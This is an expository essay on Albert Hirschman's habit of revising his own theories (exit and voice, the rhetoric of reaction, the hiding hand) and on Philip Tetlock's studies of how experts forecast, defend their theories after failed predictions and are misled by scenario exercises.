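# Self-subversion: Hirschman's practice of revising his own theories and its use in forecasting

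## Hirschman's revisions of his own theories

Self-subversion means deliberately looking for evidence that limits or contradicts a thesis one has defended. The economist Albert O. Hirschman (1915–2012) named the habit in *A Propensity to Self-Subversion*, a 1995 collection of essays. By then he had been developing theories for half a century. He had worked on the Marshall Plan and on economic development in Colombia before beginning an academic career in his forties. The psychologist Philip Tetlock later used the term for experts' willingness to consider accounts of history that would undercut their own views.

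Hirschman saw nothing remarkable in doubting other people's theories, which is ordinary academic work. The title essay, which the journal *Common Knowledge* reprinted as Hirschman's *Self-Subversion* (2019), is about the harder task of doubting one's own generalizations. A scholar has argued that some cause pushes in one direction, and later events or findings show it pushing in the other. The scholar then works out how far the opposite claim qualifies the first. *A Self-Subversive Temperament* (Ferraton and Frobert, 2014) quotes Hirschman describing this as a duty, because keeping quiet about a contrary idea once he had thought of it would have been a kind of self-censorship. He admitted that it often feels traumatic at first, but he also seems to have enjoyed it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein recalled in The New York Review of Books (2013) that Hirschman used a conference celebrating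 the thirtieth anniversary of his first book to show that one of his own central arguments was wrong.

### Exit and voice in East Germany

Hirschman's most fully developed revision concerns his best-known book, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with a firm, a party or a state can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. An unhappy customer, for example, can change brands or write to the manager. *We want out/We're staying put* (2021), a blog essay on the 1995 book, explains that Hirschman later called his original model "hydraulic". In that model, discontent builds up like steam, and exit is a safety valve that releases it, leaving less to drive a protest. More exit therefore means less voice, so a government that lets its critics emigrate should face less protest at home.

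The opposite happened in East Germany in 1989. Citizens fled to West Germany in large numbers while demonstrations in the major cities kept growing, and the combination brought down the communist regime. In *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993), Hirschman examined these events in detail and found a more complicated relation between leaving and protesting than most earlier studies had.

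Leaving fed protest in part because would-be emigrants and would-be reformers kept meeting each other. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Before the Fall*, attendance at the Monday peace prayers in Leipzig had reached 600 by February 1988, and the crowd mixed activists with people who had applied to emigrate. The flight itself also made it hard for the state to present itself as legitimate, and Hirschman thought that the spectacle gave the people who stayed a sense of their own power. Two chants went up in the same protest movement, *Wir wollen raus* ("we want out") and *Wir bleiben hier* ("we're staying here"). Activists whom Hirschman interviewed in Leipzig in May 1992 explained the second, which sounds like loyalty, as something closer to a threat: you won't get rid of us. *We want out/We're staying put* offers a sensible guess at a further mechanism: protest is less frightening when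 escape is available as a fallback, so an open border can make the people behind it bolder.

It is less clear that the same people were doing both. The 2021 essay says the same dissenters often shouted both slogans at the same rallies, but Hirschman cites a Berlin newspaper report from September 1989 that those who wanted to leave and those who wanted to stay separated during a Leipzig demonstration. This separation is consistent with the revised theory and if anything makes the case more interesting, because it means that some people's departure could strengthen the protest of others who did not want to leave.

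Hirschman credits Detlef Pollack, a sociologist of religion at the University of Leipzig, with pointing out in 1990 that the events contradicted his model insofar as it made exit and voice mainly rivals. Pollack had evidently watched the events at close range. An earlier hint came in a 1986 volume in Hirschman's honour, where the historian Rebecca Scott described slaves in Cuba who, after an 1880 statute put new obligations on slave owners, brought charges against their masters and won their freedom that way. Scott called this "voice in pursuit of exit". The "self" in self-subversion therefore needs some qualification, since other people supplied the awkward cases. Hirschman took them seriously, travelled to Berlin, Leipzig and Dresden to talk to the people involved, and published an essay that mainly undermined his own model.

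Hirschman kept the two categories and still thought the seesaw between them could happen, but he gave up the idea that it was the general rule. East Germany alone can hardly settle when to expect the seesaw, since few discontented populations have a larger and richer state next door where people speak their language. Others have since studied this question at length, including Pfaff (2006), whose *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* builds a theory of how exit and voice interact in collective action.

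### The Rhetoric of Reaction

Hirschman's second well-known reversal happened within a single book, *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), which began as an attack on the conservative politics of the 1980s. Hirschman identified three arguments that opponents of reform had used repeatedly for two centuries. Perversity is the argument that a reform will worsen the problem it aims to solve, futility is the argument that it will change nothing, and jeopardy is the argument that it will endanger an earlier and more precious gain. In Sunstein's example from The New York Review of Books, opponents of gun control can claim that restrictions will increase violence (perversity) or that they will save no lives (futility).

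Hirschman said he wrote the first five chapters in a more combative spirit than he had felt for a long time. In the closing chapters he looked for the same habits among progressives and found them. Ferraton and Frobert match each conservative argument with its progressive counterpart. Where conservatives argue perversity, progressives refuse to admit that reform could have unwanted effects at all, and warn that giving it up would be the real disaster. Against futility, progressives insist that society has to move forward and that resistance is pointless. Where conservatives see a new reform endangering an old one, progressives assume that the two will automatically support each other.

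The three arguments still describe how conservatives often talk, but Hirschman no longer suggests that stock arguments of this kind are peculiar to conservatives. The book started as a case against reaction and became a case against intransigence in general, which many of its first readers presumably found less satisfying.

### Where a theory stops holding

Hirschman insisted that revisions like these do not refute the earlier findings. He thought they help define the domains of the social world where the original relation fails, and that it still holds elsewhere.

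Whether he was entitled to say so depends on how strong his original claim was. If he claimed that exit always weakens voice, then Leipzig refuted the claim, and saying that it holds within some domain only makes the failure sound smaller. If he claimed that exit usually weakens voice, then Leipzig is an exception, and understanding it adds something to the theory. The second reading seems fairer to *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, and it is close to how Pollack put the objection. But anyone with a false theory could defend it the same way, because nearly every generalization is true somewhere. Learning that a theory holds "within its domain" is useful only if we can recognise the domain without checking whether the theory held.

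The Mises Review's *A Propensity to Self-Subversion, by Albert Hirschman* (1996) complains that Hirschman is hard to pin down, since he no sooner offers a theory than he thinks of a qualification to it. The reviewer also disliked Hirschman's politics, but the complaint doesn't depend on that. The underlying problem is roughly that a theory in which exit weakens voice, except when it strengthens it, fits any outcome. The best answer is that the East German revision came with a mechanism, in which visible flight discredits the government and emboldens those who remain. One can look for that mechanism in other countries and fail to find it. The complaint would be fair if a qualification came with no such mechanism.

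Hirschman valued doubt for reasons beyond getting theories right. In his early twenties, in 1930s Europe, he wanted to "prove Hamlet wrong" because he believed that doubt, which paralyses Hamlet, could free people to act. His own life offers some support, since he fought in Spain and worked with the Italian anti-fascist underground while rejecting every doctrine on offer. In a 1989 essay on the "overproduction of opinionated opinion", he argued that democracy depends on deliberation, which is a sham if everyone arrives with a finished opinion. Strong opinions may therefore be bad for democracy, whatever their content. Citizens need the right to their convictions but also some readiness to question them when new arguments turn up. Hirschman based this argument on what deliberation requires and did not back it with measurements of how citizens who doubt their own opinions behave, and one might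 worry that they lose to people who are sure.

Ferraton and Frobert quote Hirschman saying that his goal was to discover what could happen, not to predict trends. In 1971 he had gone further and urged social scientists to widen the range of what people think possible, even if this made them worse at telling what is probable. This complicates any claim that he was a forefather of good forecasting, because he valued self-subversion for the possibilities it opened, and a forecaster needs to know how likely they are.

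### The hiding hand

A weakness of self-subversion is that the author has to notice which of his theses needs revising. Hirschman apparently did not notice that one of his most popular ideas did.

Hirschman (1967), in *The principle of the hiding hand*, began with the Karnaphuli paper mill in what was then East Pakistan. The planners had counted on vast bamboo forests nearby, but soon after the mill opened, 85 per cent of the bamboo that supplied it flowered and died. The managers had to import pulp, collect bamboo from other parts of the country, use lumber and look into faster-growing species. Had the planners foreseen this, they would probably never have built the mill. Yet by Hirschman's account it survived, employed thousands and ended up with a more varied supply of raw material. He generalized that people underestimate both the difficulties of a project and their own ability to solve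 problems, by roughly the same amount, so the two errors cancel out. A "hiding hand" conceals the difficulties and so tricks people into worthwhile projects they would otherwise not dare to start. Hirschman wrote that people "typically" take on new tasks in this way.

Nobody tested the principle systematically for almost fifty years. In 2016, the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg did so in *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance*, using data on 2,062 projects in 104 countries. The projects dated from 1927 to 2013 and included dams, railways, roads, bridges and power plants. For each project's cost ratio, he divided the actual construction cost by the estimate at the time of the decision to build, and for its benefit ratio he divided actual use, normally in the first year, by forecast use. If the hiding hand were typical, the benefit ratio should be higher than the cost ratio.

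In Flyvbjerg's data, the average benefit overrun was lower than the average cost overrun for all eight types of project. Costs averaged 1.39 times the estimate and benefits 0.90 times the forecast, so there were no extra benefits to offset the extra cost. Dams cost almost twice what their planners had expected. Railways ran 40 per cent over budget and attracted 34 per cent fewer passengers than forecast. Cost overruns exceeded benefit overruns in 80 per cent of projects. Flyvbjerg reports a p-value below 0.0001 for the overall comparison, meaning that so large a gap would hardly ever arise by chance if the hiding hand were typical. He also checked Hirschman's further claim that planners learn from experience to judge risk better, and found no sign of this in the larger samples. Cost overruns showed no clear trend over the decades, and benefits fell further short of forecasts by about half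 a per cent a year.

The 80 per cent figure must rest on the 327 projects with both costs and benefits on record, not on the full 2,062, because classifying a project requires both. The averages for the 327 were much the same as for the full sample, though (1.53 for costs and 0.89 for benefits). A more serious limitation is that the test compares overruns and doesn't directly measure whether a project was worth building. A dam with forecast benefits of three times its cost can go 40 per cent over budget, fall a little short on output, and still be worth building. The numbers do rule out Hirschman's mechanism, in which unexpected benefits rescue projects from unexpected costs, as a typical pattern.

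Flyvbjerg also criticizes how Hirschman got his result. Hirschman had studied only eleven projects, all financed by the World Bank. Walter Salant of the Brookings Institution told him privately that the analysis covered only cases where people had underestimated both the difficulties and their ability to solve them. Hirschman privately conceded the point and admitted that he had wanted to emphasize unexpected successes, but he did not tell his readers. The book included some caveats, including a mention of bankruptcies and white elephants, but the magazine version, which reached more people at first, left them out.

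In his 1994 essay "A Propensity to Self-Subversion", Hirschman bristled at colleagues who described him as against theory, which makes it harder to excuse the hiding hand as a mere story. In a 1995 preface to the reissued book, he admitted to a "hidden agenda": he had wanted to celebrate the epic adventure of development. But Flyvbjerg quotes nothing from those years in which Hirschman takes back the word "typically". The paper mill had by then become a disastrous failure, and Flyvbjerg (2018), in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, accuses Hirschman of having glossed over such reversals when confronted with them.

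That second article was a response to three defenders of Hirschman. Lepenies (2018), in *Statistical Tests as a Hindrance to Understanding*, blamed the method, not the principle. Room (2018), in *The Hiding Hand*, found it hard to dispute that Hirschman's evidence was thin, but wanted the test to count a project's wider effects on development. Flyvbjerg answered with a review of transport research in which such effects, where they exist, typically add 10 to 20 per cent to the benefits, seldom enough to justify a bad project. Ika (2018), in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, called the test a straw man. He had asked World Bank supervisors to rate 161 projects they knew from memory, and found the hiding hand four times as common as its opposite, the reverse of Flyvbjerg's ratio. The supervisors used a seven-point scale, and Ika counted four of the seven answers as success. Flyvbjerg's records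 of money and traffic are better evidence, although first-year use is a crude measure of a project's eventual benefit to a country.

In March 2015 Sunstein told Flyvbjerg that the hiding hand was a mechanism a keen observer had noticed, not a testable hypothesis. But by September the two had written a paper together, *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2015), in which they treat Hirschman's phenomenon as a special case.

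Hirschman said that self-subversion leaves the original theory as a special case. By that standard, the principle of the hiding hand survives with a smaller domain, which Flyvbjerg has measured at about a fifth of projects. Denmark's Great Belt bridge, one of these projects, cost 45 per cent more than planned, and its benefits beat the forecast by 90 per cent. But Flyvbjerg and Ika agree that the circumstances in which the hiding hand works still need study. Until someone identifies them, a planner deciding whether to build cannot know whether the project will be in that fifth.

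## Tetlock's studies of how experts treat challenges to their theories

Whereas Hirschman chose which of his own theses to revise, Philip Tetlock studied how hundreds of political experts react when events go against a theory they hold. In his talk *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, Tetlock (2007) described how political advisers responded to their mistakes about the Soviet Union in the 1980s. Liberals had been sure that Ronald Reagan was a dangerous idiot, and conservatives that the Soviet system was permanent. Mikhail Gorbachev's rise and the Soviet collapse should have troubled both camps, but each rationalized its errors. Tetlock used an older term for this, "outcome-irrelevant learning structure", which roughly means that people draw the same lesson whatever happens.

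### Close calls

Many of these rationalizations are counterfactuals, claims about what would have happened if some past condition had been different. In a close-call counterfactual, a small change to the past would have produced a very different outcome. In Quebec's 1995 referendum, for example, independence lost by little more than one percentage point, so a slightly different campaign might have broken up Canada.

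Tetlock (1998), in *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses*, studied how experts treat close calls that undermine their theories and close calls that rescue them. In the first of two studies, experts on world politics judged scenarios in which history nearly took another course. They tended to reject the scenarios that undermined their own account of the past, a reaction Tetlock summed up as "I was not almost wrong". For instance, someone who believes that nuclear deterrence reliably prevents war has a motive to deny that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 nearly led to war.

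In the second study, experts whose forecasts had failed welcomed close calls. An expert who had predicted that communist hardliners would hold on to the Soviet Union could point to the coup of August 1991, which might have succeeded with more competent plotters. Tetlock called this defence "I was almost right". It seems to have persuaded the people who used it, because experts whose forecasts had failed rated their own reading of the situation almost as highly as experts whose forecasts had come true. Politicians reason this way too. Winston Churchill insisted that the disastrous Gallipoli campaign had almost worked, and some historians agree with him.

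Neither reaction is a mistake in itself. Some forecasts do nearly come true, and strong evidence for a theory is a reason to doubt that history came close to contradicting it. The combination is suspicious, because it would be odd if accidents could easily have changed the outcome whenever a theory fails but never when it succeeds. Tetlock found both reactions most strongly in experts with a high need for closure, a measured preference for simple, settled explanations over open questions. That makes a double standard likely in this group, but it doesn't show that any particular expert who used one of the arguments was applying a double standard.

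Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow studied the first reaction further in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001). A covering law is a general rule meant to explain many events, such as that countries band together against any power that threatens to dominate them. The paper's correlational studies found three ways in which experts protect such a rule.

The outbreak of the First World War illustrates these defences. Archduke Franz Ferdinand's driver took a wrong turning in Sarajevo and stopped near an assassin, so one could argue that a better-briefed driver would have prevented the war. Someone who believes that the structure of European power made war inevitable can reply that the assassination was not so easy to prevent, perhaps because there were several assassins in the city that day. Or they can grant that the archduke might have lived but deny that this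 would have kept the peace that summer. Finally, they can concede both points and argue that some other crisis would have started much the same war within a few years.

Experts tended to resist close calls more if they were committed to a covering law or had a high need for closure. Commitment to a covering law was linked to resistance much more strongly among experts with a high need for closure than among those with a low one. We can't tell from a correlational study, though, whether closed-minded experts cling to laws or whether years of defending a law make people closed-minded.

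### Excuses and honest limits

These are belief-system defences, arguments that protect a theory from a failed prediction or an awkward counterfactual. Hirschman's claim that his theories still hold within some domain can sound like another such defence, because saying that a theory is true except in East Germany protects it about as well as saying that it was almost right about East Germany.

Hirschman could have defended his model of exit and voice if he had wanted to. He might have argued that 1989 was a fluke, because Hungary happened to open its border at the wrong moment for the East German government. Or he might have argued that the inverse relationship between exit and voice would have reappeared if the government had let its critics go sooner. Both arguments are reasonable, and the second might be right. But anyone who accepted them would still expect that, in the next discontented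 country, letting people leave will quieten those who stay.

Hirschman's actual revision changes that expectation. Under it, a conspicuous mass departure may bring more people onto the streets, so a government that opens its border in the hope of calm could be making a serious mistake. I think the most useful test of whether a limit is honest is whether it changes what its author would predict about a case that hasn't happened yet, because this test doesn't depend on the author's motives. An expert who says "I was almost right" usually fails it, having nothing new to predict. Hirschman passes only in part, because he named a way exit can strengthen voice but didn't say how likely it is in any given country.

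### Expert Political Judgment

Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) connects these habits of argument with forecasting records. Over almost twenty years, 284 experts judged the chances of political and economic events, mostly one to five years ahead. According to the economist Jason Collins, in a piece also titled *Expert Political judgment*, each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing strength, keeping it or gaining it at the next election. The experts divided ten points among the outcomes according to how likely they thought each was.

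Accounts of the book disagree about how many forecasts there were. A review of *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's 2015 book with the journalist Dan Gardner, gives 82,361, while others give about 28,000. *Predicting the Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2025), an article Tetlock co-wrote, gives nearly 30,000. The larger figure probably counts every probability, and the smaller ones count questions answered. At three probabilities per question, 82,361 probabilities would correspond to about 27,454 answered questions.

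Tetlock sorted the experts into foxes and hedgehogs, a distinction he took from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Berlin had taken it from a fragment of Greek poetry in which the fox knows many things and the hedgehog knows one big thing. Tetlock used "hedgehogs" for experts who explain most events by one big theory, and "foxes" for those who combine many partial explanations and doubt grand theories. According to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, foxes often changed direction while explaining a forecast, using words like "although" and "however". Tetlock placed experts on a scale between the two types with a questionnaire that drew partly on measures of need for closure, so the book's results are not wholly independent support for the earlier studies.

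Foxes forecast better on two measures, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70 per cent chance, about 70 per cent of them should occur. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. A forecaster can be well calibrated without discriminating. If 12 per cent of a group of countries will acquire nuclear weapons, someone who gives every country a 12 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated but can't help anyone decide which countries to watch.

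Foxes also did better than hedgehogs on the second measure, separating events from non-events, so caution alone does not explain their advantage. Hedgehogs favour probabilities near zero and one, and caution could improve foxes' calibration by helping them avoid the largest errors. But moving every forecast towards the middle does not help separate events from non-events. Foxes still did worse than formal statistical models.

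The book showed that specialists struggled to beat well-informed outsiders, and that they had trouble beating a simple projection of past rates on questions about changes of leader, policy or economic performance. Many readers took the book to mean that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, but Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) reject that reading in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

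### How far experts moved after a wrong forecast

Tetlock also measured how much experts changed their minds. Bayesian updating means changing a probability by as much as probability theory requires, given the new evidence. To calculate that amount, Tetlock needed to know how confident an expert was in their own view of the situation, and how likely the event was if that view was right and if a rival view was right. The experts gave these numbers before the outcome was known, so their own answers determined how much confidence they should lose if they were wrong.

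An invented example shows the calculation. An expert gives her theory a 0.70 chance of being right and its only rival 0.30. The event has a probability of 0.8 if her theory is right and 0.2 if the rival is right. It then fails to happen, an outcome with a probability of 0.2 under her theory and 0.8 under the rival. Her belief in her theory should now be

(0.70 × 0.2) / (0.70 × 0.2 + 0.30 × 0.8) = 0.14 / 0.38 ≈ 0.37.

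The evidence therefore requires a fall of about 0.33. After a wrong forecast, hedgehogs moved 19 per cent of the required amount and foxes 59 per cent, so a typical hedgehog in this example would stop near 0.64 and a typical fox near 0.50. The fox now regards the two theories as about equally likely, which still gives her own more credit than the evidence supports. The hedgehog still thinks her theory is more likely, although her own estimates imply that the rival now is. If she kept moving at the same rate, her probability would still be slightly above 0.50 after three such failures in a row, when full updating would have brought it below 0.04.

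Experts can also make an error before the outcome is known. The expert in the example should give the event a probability of 0.62 (0.70 × 0.8 + 0.30 × 0.2), since her rival may be right. Few of Tetlock's experts made this adjustment without prompting. Collins writes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that they almost always calculated the odds as if their own interpretation were correct, which here means saying 0.8. Many also remembered giving higher probabilities to the events that happened than they really had, though foxes did this less. Someone who misremembers a bad forecast as a decent one has little reason to update.

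### Self-subversive scenarios

The fifth chapter of *Expert Political Judgment* returns to counterfactuals. According to its title, foxes are more willing than hedgehogs to "entertain self-subversive scenarios", which are alternative histories that would weaken the expert's own position. In one of them, the Soviet Communist Party removes Stalin early and a gentler form of communism follows decades before Gorbachev. Conservatives who regarded Soviet repression as built into the system tended to resist this scenario, while liberals found it easier to accept. A scenario is therefore self-subversive only for some experts, and Tetlock wanted to know how people treat the ones that count against their own positions.

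The chapter shows that foxes were more willing than hedgehogs to consider self-subversive scenarios, and earlier parts of the book show that foxes forecast more accurately. These findings don't establish that considering such scenarios improves forecasts. Foxes also updated more, had less faith in any single theory and avoided extreme probabilities. Any of these could account for their better scores, and their willingness to imagine awkward histories could be part of the same temperament. To isolate the effect of considering these scenarios, one would have to compare experts who were alike in the other respects, or get some experts to consider them and see whether their later forecasts improved.

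It is also easier to entertain a scenario that challenges one's theory than to go looking for one. Tetlock presented experts with alternative histories and recorded their reactions, so a fox only had to agree that Stalin's removal might have changed everything. Hirschman went to Leipzig to find out how badly his model had failed.

### The case for hedgehogs

Tetlock devoted a chapter to the hedgehogs' objections, many of which concerned scoring. An analyst who warns of coups may reasonably prefer several false alarms to one missed coup, but a scoring system that treats the two errors alike penalizes that choice. Some experts may also have faced harder questions than others, and some forecasts failed by a narrow margin or came true a year late. Tetlock adjusted the scores for such objections, which narrowed the gap between hedgehogs and foxes but did not close it.

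The measure of updating already allows for a hedgehog's valid objection that one surprise is a poor reason to abandon a theory that has explained a great deal. An expert with strong grounds for her theory could have given it a prior probability of 0.95, and one who thought the event a weak test could have rated it about equally likely under both theories. Either expert would then have needed to update only slightly. Hedgehogs updated less than their own numbers required. Some may have discovered afterwards that the question was a bad test, for instance because a condition they had assumed never held. Foxes could fairly have raised the same objection, but they still updated three times as much.

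The argument that bold theories are valuable is harder to answer with forecasting scores. Unless someone pushes a simple idea much further than the evidence allows, foxes will have no clear ideas to combine. Hirschman could subvert himself only because he had first written a book with a strong thesis. Hedgehogs also correctly predict some changes that nobody else expected. Tetlock's answer was that they also raise many false alarms. That settles the question for someone choosing a forecaster, but it is much less relevant to a university deciding whom to hire, and a field entirely of foxes might have too few strong theories to challenge.

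### Tetlock's later work

In their 2024 study, Tetlock and colleagues tested experts over much longer periods, using questions that Tetlock had asked in 1988 and 1997 and that the team could finally score in 2022. The experts had estimated the chances, over 5, 10 and 25 years, of countries declaring themselves nuclear powers and, in 1997 only, of national borders changing. The researchers used the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

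Specialists in nuclear proliferation averaged 0.034 and the other forecasters 0.057. When specialists said that a country was more likely than not to go nuclear, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, against 45 per cent for the others. On borders, specialists had no advantage (0.097 against 0.092). Expertise can therefore help even over decades, at least on some subjects, which is more encouraging than the 2005 book. But the samples were tiny (13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997), and the researchers had no measure of thinking style, so the study can't show whether foxes keep their advantage over 25 years.

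Its treatment of close calls is more relevant to self-subversion. The researchers tested the defence "I was almost right" by recalculating everyone's scores as if certain near misses had happened, so experts could not count only the ones that helped them. Counting Iran as a nuclear power from 2008 slightly increased the proliferation specialists' lead. Counting a nuclear war between 1997 and 2007 reversed their lead on the separate question of nuclear war, because they had thought one less likely than the other forecasters had. With that change, their average Brier score was 0.85, against 0.73 for the rest.

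Tetlock and colleagues also propose that rival schools of thought state in advance how far a given result would change their minds. Outside reviewers would then grade each side on how much it explains away awkward findings and on whether its revisions lead to new discoveries. This is close to the test that separates Hirschman's revision from an excuse, with the advantage that outsiders apply it. The procedure may not produce much agreement. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, including Tetlock, arranged a similar collaboration in *Belief Updating in AI-Risk Debates* (2025). It brought together forecasters who feared a catastrophe from artificial intelligence and forecasters who doubted it, and the two groups still disagreed widely.

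Counterfactuals are also impossible to check. Gill and colleagues suggest testing historians instead on what they call retrodiction, which means predicting what evidence about the past will show before seeing it. For example, the United Kingdom's National Archives hold back many government documents for twenty years. Historians often know that a file exists without knowing its contents, so they could publish their predictions, and how confident they are in them, before the file opens. Organizers could also run tournaments using documents that they have read but the contestants have not.

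A historian who writes down what an archive should contain before reading it will find it harder to claim afterwards that the documents fit the theory all along. But retrodiction can't settle every dispute about close calls. A newly opened file might show that a president came within an hour of ordering an air strike, and historians would still have to argue about what the other side would have done next.

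## Experiments in which imagining alternatives distorted probabilities

Tetlock's foxes were more willing to imagine awkward alternatives, and they also forecast better. Tetlock ran several experiments to see whether getting experts to imagine more alternatives would improve their judgment. The exercises made experts less sure that history had to turn out as it did, but they also led many experts to give probabilities that could not all be right. Foxes made the largest errors of this kind.

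### Why detail makes a scenario seem likelier

In a 2015 seminar on Edge, Tetlock described an example used to train forecasters. One group of people judges the chance that a flood somewhere in North America will kill at least 1,000 people in the next thirty years. Another group judges the chance that an earthquake will make a dam collapse and cause such a flood. The second event can't be more likely, because every flood that fits the second description also fits the first. But the collapsing dam makes a better story, and people easily slip from judging how probable something is to judging how good the story is.

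Support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, describes a related error more exactly. It starts from the idea that people judge descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description A has some support, s(A), which is how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The probability that this person gives to A, when the alternative is B, is

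P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Unpacking means splitting one possible outcome into several detailed ways it could happen. This reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes others more vivid, so the parts usually have more support in total than the whole had. For example, "the separatists win an election, call a referendum during a recession and win it narrowly" brings much more to mind than "Canada breaks up". Someone who judges several such paths one at a time can easily give them a higher total probability than they first gave to a break-up.

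Unpacking can also correct a mistake. A driver whose car won't start may think only of the battery and the fuel, and put too little probability on other causes until a mechanic lists them. In politics it's harder to tell whether a list has reminded someone of real dangers or only made remote ones vivid. If the probabilities total more than one, at least one of them is too high, but you can't tell which from the total.

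### The Cuban missile crisis, day by day

Tetlock and Lebow's 2001 paper, *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, reports three experiments as well as the correlational studies. In the first experiment, 76 experts went through the missile crisis of October 1962 day by day, and their estimates formed two kinds of curve. An inevitability curve tracks how likely a peaceful ending seemed on each day, until it seemed certain. An impossibility curve tracks how likely a more violent ending still seemed, until its probability fell to zero. The two curves should be mirror images, because if peace has a probability of 0.70 on a given day, violence must have a probability of 0.30.

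Tetlock and Lebow asked some of the experts to consider close calls that might have led to violence. The crisis had many of these, such as when an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace on 27 October. These experts thought a violent ending had remained possible for longer than the other experts did, so the exercise weakened the impression that peace had been inevitable.

The curves were not mirror images, though. The total averaged 1.19 when Tetlock and Lebow added one group's estimates of peace to a separate group's estimates of war, and was about 1.04 when they added the two estimates from a single person.

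The question probably explains the difference. An expert asked about peace thinks of reasons for peace, such as how frightened both leaders were, while an expert asked about war thinks of stray planes and submarines. Neither sees the other's answer, so nothing prompts them to notice the conflict. (The simplest form of support theory doesn't predict this, since two opposite judgments should total one even if different people make them. People must also be thinking harder about the outcome named in the question than about its opposite.) But someone who has just given peace 0.70 knows that war can't have more than 0.30 and answers accordingly. That keeps the total near one, but it doesn't make 0.70 right. If asked about war first, the same person might have given it 0.45 and then had to give peace 0.55.

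The second experiment tested unpacking. A group of 34 experts divided the violent endings into those that stayed in the Caribbean and those that spread beyond it. They then separated endings with fewer than 100 casualties from endings with more, and split the bloodier ones into conventional and nuclear war. This made them less confident that the crisis would end peacefully. Experts with a low need for closure changed their estimates considerably more than those with a high need, and were more prone to give the parts too much probability. A high need for closure makes experts resist awkward close calls, but here it seems to have protected them from overestimating the parts.

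None of these experts learned anything new about 1962 during the exercise, and they would already have known that the war might have been nuclear. Their estimates changed because of how the researchers had put the question. The higher estimates of war may still have been right, since people who know that a crisis ended peacefully tend to underrate how dangerous it was at the time.

The third experiment repeated the unpacking on a much larger subject, the West's rise to world dominance. The alternatives included no civilization dominating the world and China dominating it. Unpacking again made the alternatives seem more likely, so the effect isn't limited to a nuclear crisis, where everyone can picture the worst.

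### Scenario exercises about the future

Chapter 7 of *Expert Political Judgment* moves from the past to forecasts. Businesses pay consultants to lead scenario exercises, which are meant to correct overconfidence by having managers imagine a wide range of futures and work out how each might come about. According to the economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2006), Tetlock tried these exercises on political experts, who imagined futures for Canada and for the Japanese economy.

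In the Canadian exercise, as Collins describes it, the experts first answered a simple question about whether Quebec would secede, and their probabilities totalled 1.0, as they should. When they then gave probabilities for detailed combinations of separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of acrimony, the average total rose to 1.58, and to 2.09 among foxes. In a passage that Caplan quotes, Tetlock describes how the stories grow until the Maritime provinces are clinging to Ontario and Alberta is flirting with the United States. Each step sounds plausible, but as the story grows it gets harder to keep in mind all the futures in which Canadians argue for a few more years and little changes.

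According to Steve LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of the book, experts who imagined a scenario raised its probability more than dilettantes did, presumably because experts have more material for a convincing story. Probabilities also rose more for scenarios of change than for scenarios of the status quo.

That last finding matters because scenario exercises often end by dividing every probability by the total so that they add up to one again. This rescaling restores the original forecast only if the exercise inflated every outcome in the same proportion.

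Suppose someone gives Quebec's secession a probability of 0.30 and staying in Canada 0.70. She then unpacks secession into several paths, to which she gives 0.60 in total, and staying into paths to which she gives 0.80. The sum is 1.40. Rescaling gives secession

0.60 / 1.40 ≈ 0.43.

Her probabilities are now coherent, but her forecast has moved by 13 percentage points without any new evidence. If Quebec stays, her squared error on secession doubles from 0.09 (0.30²) to about 0.18 (0.43²).

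Something like this seems to have happened to the foxes. Collins reports that after rescaling, their accuracy fell to the level of the hedgehogs, whom they normally beat. LeCompte adds that hedgehogs who saw the contradiction in their numbers tended to go back to their original forecasts, while foxes moved towards the proportions they had arrived at during the exercise. The hedgehogs did well to ignore the exercise. Caplan concludes that it isn't very hard to make people too open-minded, whatever the literature on overconfidence might suggest. The result is also awkward for the consultants, whose method confused the foxes and did little to open the hedgehogs' minds.

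The result about accuracy is much less certain than the result about totals. A total of 2.09 is wrong whatever happens to Canada, but whether a forecast of 0.43 is worse than one of 0.30 depends on the outcome. The evidence comes from exercises about just two countries, and more participants would not have helped much because they were all forecasting the same two futures. Caplan notes that the exercises raised the probabilities of events that didn't happen, but any exercise that makes people expect upheaval will do that in a decade without upheaval. If Quebec had seceded, the squared error in the example would have fallen from 0.49 to 0.33, and the consultants could have cited the exercise as a success. LeCompte's summary cites only "limited evidence" of a loss of accuracy.

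There are still reasons to expect some harm on average. If events given a probability of 0.30 do happen 30 per cent of the time, moving all those forecasts to 0.43 raises the average squared error from 0.21 to about 0.23, a small increase compared with the doubling in the single case. But the experts in Tetlock's book already overestimated the probability of change, specialists more so than dilettantes. An exercise that makes change easier to picture pushes their forecasts further in the wrong direction. The same exercise might help a group that habitually underestimates change.

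The exercises differed somewhat from self-subversion because the experts imagined every sort of future, including ones that did not threaten their own theories. Unlike Hirschman after 1989, an expert who has only imagined Canada breaking up has no new evidence, and so should not change their forecast much.

### Asking the question both ways

In the Edge seminar, Tetlock warned that imagining scenarios can make probabilities add up to more than one, but he still recommended it for thinking about the past, as a way to "fight fire with fire". Hindsight makes the actual outcome seem more predictable than it was. Imagining other outcomes makes them seem more likely, so the second error can offset the first.

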